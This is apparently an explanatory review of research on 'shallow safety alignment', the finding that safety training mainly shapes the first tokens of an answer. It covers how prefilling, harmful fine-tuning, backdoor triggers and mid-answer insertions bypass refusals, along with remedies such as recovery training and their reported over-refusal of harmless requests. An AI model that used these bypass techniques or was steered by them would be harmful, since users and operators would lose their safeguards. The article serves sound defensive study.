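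Fine-tuning remained a threat to safeguards in 2026, more than two years after Qi's paper. It is less certain how easily it works on the newest commercial models, because companies have since replaced the models tested in 2025 and can change their filters at any time.

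## What is shallow safety alignment, and has the idea held up?

Qi's 2023 experiments showed that a few updates to a model's weights could undo its safety alignment, but didn't explain why it was so easy. He and seven co-authors offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which won the ICLR award. They argue that safety alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. The model learns to open with a phrase such as "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows. If something gets the model past that opening, it tends to continue much as it would have without safety training.

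The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. A deeply aligned model would return to a refusal even after it had started to give a harmful answer. The diagnosis has held up well, as later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. The remedies have been less successful, and several researchers now think depth is only part of the problem.

A small example from the paper shows how a model can look safe without being safe. Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, whose first token is h₁. The probability that the model gives this answer is

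P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the answer unprompted and passes an ordinary safety test. But training hasn't changed how the model behaves after the first token, so anyone who can supply that token is certain to get the rest. Real models are less extreme, and the experiments measure how close they come to this case.

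### How the first words decide an answer

The researchers first tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety alignment, on HEx-PHI, the test set from the fine-tuning study. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had reported the same figures in their June preprint.

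A base model's training data evidently includes enough refusals for the model to continue one once it has begun. Safety training can therefore produce good results on standard tests by teaching the model only how to begin a refusal, and the aligned version of Llama 2 does start 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To find out whether training really takes this shortcut, the researchers compared aligned and base models token by token. At each position in an answer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The KL divergence measures how far two such sets of probabilities differ:

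D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 if both models give every token the same probability. The researchers gave both models the same harmful answers and computed the divergence at each position. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

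They suggest two reasons. First, people who write example answers for training don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the training data doesn't show the model how to recover. Second, in the next stage of training, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad beginning, so it is rarely penalised for what follows one.

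Shallow alignment would explain several attacks that had looked unrelated. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Prefilling five harmful tokens made the aligned Llama 2 continue harmfully 42.1% of the time, and prefilling forty raised this to 57.0%. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and according to the preprint, Anthropic had begun to offer prefilling as a feature of Claude. Other attackers search for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely, or sample many answers until one starts without a refusal.

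Fine-tuning attacks also fit the pattern. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples from 2023, the first few tokens of each answer produced the largest updates, and the model's predictions changed most at those tokens. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six.

The researchers hypothesize that the accidental damage from harmless data has a similar cause. Chatbots learn to open helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a customer's examples often go straight to the answer. Training away the stock phrase takes large updates to the opening tokens, which may disturb the refusals too. Consistent with this, in one test on a dataset of summaries, ten updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 raised it only to 25.5%.

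As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers had already noticed that training affects early tokens most, and attackers had exploited this. Qi's team connected the attacks to a common cause and tested whether removing it would help. They don't claim that this cause accounts for every weakness.

### Teaching a model to recover

The first remedy uses "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Ordinary training data has nothing like this because the text is incoherent.

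The training objective has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.2, trains the model to refuse when given a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second part, with a weight of 0.8, keeps the model close to its original answers to harmless instructions. The researchers applied this to the aligned Llama 2, using only 256 harmful requests.

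| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request presented as computer code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The improvement was largest for the attack that most resembles the training data and much smaller for attacks that disguise the request. The model became slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming barely changed.

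Training on longer harmful beginnings protected the model against longer attacks. With beginnings of at most five tokens, a five-token attack succeeded 3.0% of the time, but a forty-token attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With beginnings of up to 100 tokens, a 160-token attack succeeded 6.7% of the time.

Harmful fine-tuning still worked against the improved model, which gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% for the original. The researchers had to apply their remedy to a finished model, because Meta hasn't released the data and methods it used to align Llama 2. They expect this made the remedy less effective than it could be.

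### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The second remedy is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It limits how far the first five tokens of an answer can move away from the original model's predictions, and leaves the later ones almost free. It does this by multiplying the usual update for each token by a weight:

weight = 2 × σ(β × Δ)

Δ is the log of the token's probability in the original aligned model minus the log of its probability in the current one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As training makes a token more likely, Δ becomes negative and the weight shrinks.

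The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training makes a token ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.02 if β is 2 and 0.89 if β is 0.1. So the opening soon barely changes, while the rest of the answer keeps adapting to the customer's examples.

On the 100 harmful examples, this cut attack success from 88.9% to 4.6%. It also worked against the obedient persona (79.5% to 8.1%) and the backdoor (90.9% to 10.9% with the trigger present). Llama 2 learned two of three ordinary tasks almost as well as before, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma showed no such loss.

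Further tests support the focus on early tokens. With a weak limit on every token, the harmful examples succeeded 86.2% of the time, while a strong limit almost always stopped them but cut accuracy on the mathematics problems to 2.1%. The remedy also needs ten initial steps at a reduced learning rate. Without them, the obedient persona still succeeded 69.6% of the time.

Like other safeguards on fine-tuning services, this one doesn't cover open models, and it has a weakness even on a company's own service. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *No, of Course I Can!* that the known fine-tuning attacks were themselves shallow, and that deeper attacks can get past safeguards that work at the level of single tokens.

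The Princeton researchers were cautious about how much they had solved. Mittal told O'Regan that deep safety alignment was necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient. Henderson called the trade-off between safety and usefulness "a careful balancing act". Qi said that a model whose first defence fails "should still learn to recover from its failure". But he also said, "If the first few tokens are safe, then it will be safe", which later work has shown isn't always true.

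### Why training stays near the surface

Two later papers try to explain why shallow alignment arises. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1. The KL divergence between its aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything after them. Later positions therefore keep many of the base model's preferences.

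In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a simpler reason why alignment is shallow. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict how it will continue, so training has little error to correct and changes little. They prove that alignment stays shallow under these conditions for two common training methods.

The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token. In the paper's measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised case. The explanation still fits Qi's first experiment well, because a base model that can already finish a refusal on its own has little to learn from the later part.

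### How deep is deep enough?

Bach and colleagues also tested Qi's recovery training on Llama 2, where it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their own method, which suppresses tokens that the base model prefers and the aligned model doesn't, did about as well, at 0.5%. Newer models were harder to protect. Their method cut the rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

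*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, October 2025) reported a harder test, in which models' answers began with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. With 25 tokens, refusal rates on one standard test fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, a family of open models that OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Those models are now old, and it is uncertain how the newest commercial ones would do.

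Qi's recovery training helped at first, but its effect faded, and the refusal rate was about 40% at 500 tokens. That is a partial success, since Qi's examples stopped at 100 tokens and ordinary models hardly refused at all at 500. But the decline suggests that the model had learned to recover within a certain distance rather than learning a general rule.

The depth was also easily lost. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmless dataset from Qi's 2023 study, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 refused only 10% of the time at a depth of 100 tokens, down from 90%. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made Llama 2 more resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but they measured its answers to plain requests. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps harmless fine-tuning removes the ability to recover but leaves the opening refusal intact.

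Zhang and colleagues report another drawback, which supports Henderson's warning. Recovery-trained Llama 2 refused more harmless requests than the original did, although Gemma 2 showed almost no such effect.

Their alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged. They insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, and the model often then refuses to continue. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at that marker works better, with refusal rates of nearly 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and few false alarms. So these models still detect internally that an answer is harmful while they write it, which means their alignment is shallower in behavior than in detection. Like other filters, this one helps only if the operator controls how the model runs.

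Training can also deepen safety alignment without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, sorted from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer before this training was already closer to the safe one. Training runs in three stages, each starting from the previous stage's model.

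They measured, on a log scale, how much less likely alignment made each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the reduction averaged 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the sorted data. Even ordinary training therefore has some effect deep in an answer, so the difference between shallow and deep alignment is a matter of degree. With the sorted data, prefilling attacks on Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, succeeded 23.5% of the time instead of 60.0%, which is still a serious weakness.

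### Harm that starts later in an answer

Qi's definition of deep alignment concerns answers that begin harmfully, while two papers from June 2026 look at answers that begin safely. Lyu and colleagues found that a short piece of harmful text could turn an answer harmful even after the model had been refusing for many tokens. This worked more than 75% of the time on both Llama 2 and Gemma 2.

In their tests, recovery training cut the success rate of 25-token attacks from 75.3% to 3.8% at the start of an answer, and from 76.6% to 18.4% at a random later point. However, they used harmful beginnings of a fixed length, while Qi had varied the length, so his original recipe might do somewhat better or worse. When they trained the model to recover from harmful text anywhere in a refusal, the success rate of attacks at a later point fell to 2.7%.

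Park and Kim (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*. They call shallow safety a special case of a broader weakness, in which a few tokens inserted at any point can change how safely a model behaves. They too trained models on answers with disturbances in the middle, which also helped against attacks on the opening.

They add that a model's internal tendency to refuse doesn't predict how well it resists such insertions. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' signal, because a model may detect harm and still continue, but it is a reason not to treat the signal as protection.

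These results narrow Qi's claim more than they refute it. He was right that models recover poorly once an answer starts badly, and both papers extend his remedy of training on damaged answers. He may have been wrong to treat the start as the only place that needed defending. The practical risk is mostly with open models, because an attacker has to control part of the model's output.

### Do reasoning models think before they refuse?

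Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give them time to notice a harmful request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this at Princeton on four open models, including gpt-oss. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Its AUROC was between 84% and 95%, where guessing gives 50%. The first token itself was almost no use for prediction, so the information was in the internal state.

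The reasoning that followed seldom changed the result. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after the first 20% and sampled several final answers, the answers nearly always agreed with each other. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

This extends the early-token idea to a new kind of model but places the decision earlier, because the signal appears as the model finishes reading the request, before it has written anything. Ri and colleagues note that some requests are obviously harmful or harmless, so an early decision is a fault only when it is wrong and the model's reasoning fails to correct it.

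*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) proposes using the early decision instead of spreading safety evenly over the answer. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then commits to a decision, then replies. The difference between the trained and untrained models is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed with it, in both directions. Training made the reply itself more resistant, but an attacker who can control the decision would still have an obvious target.
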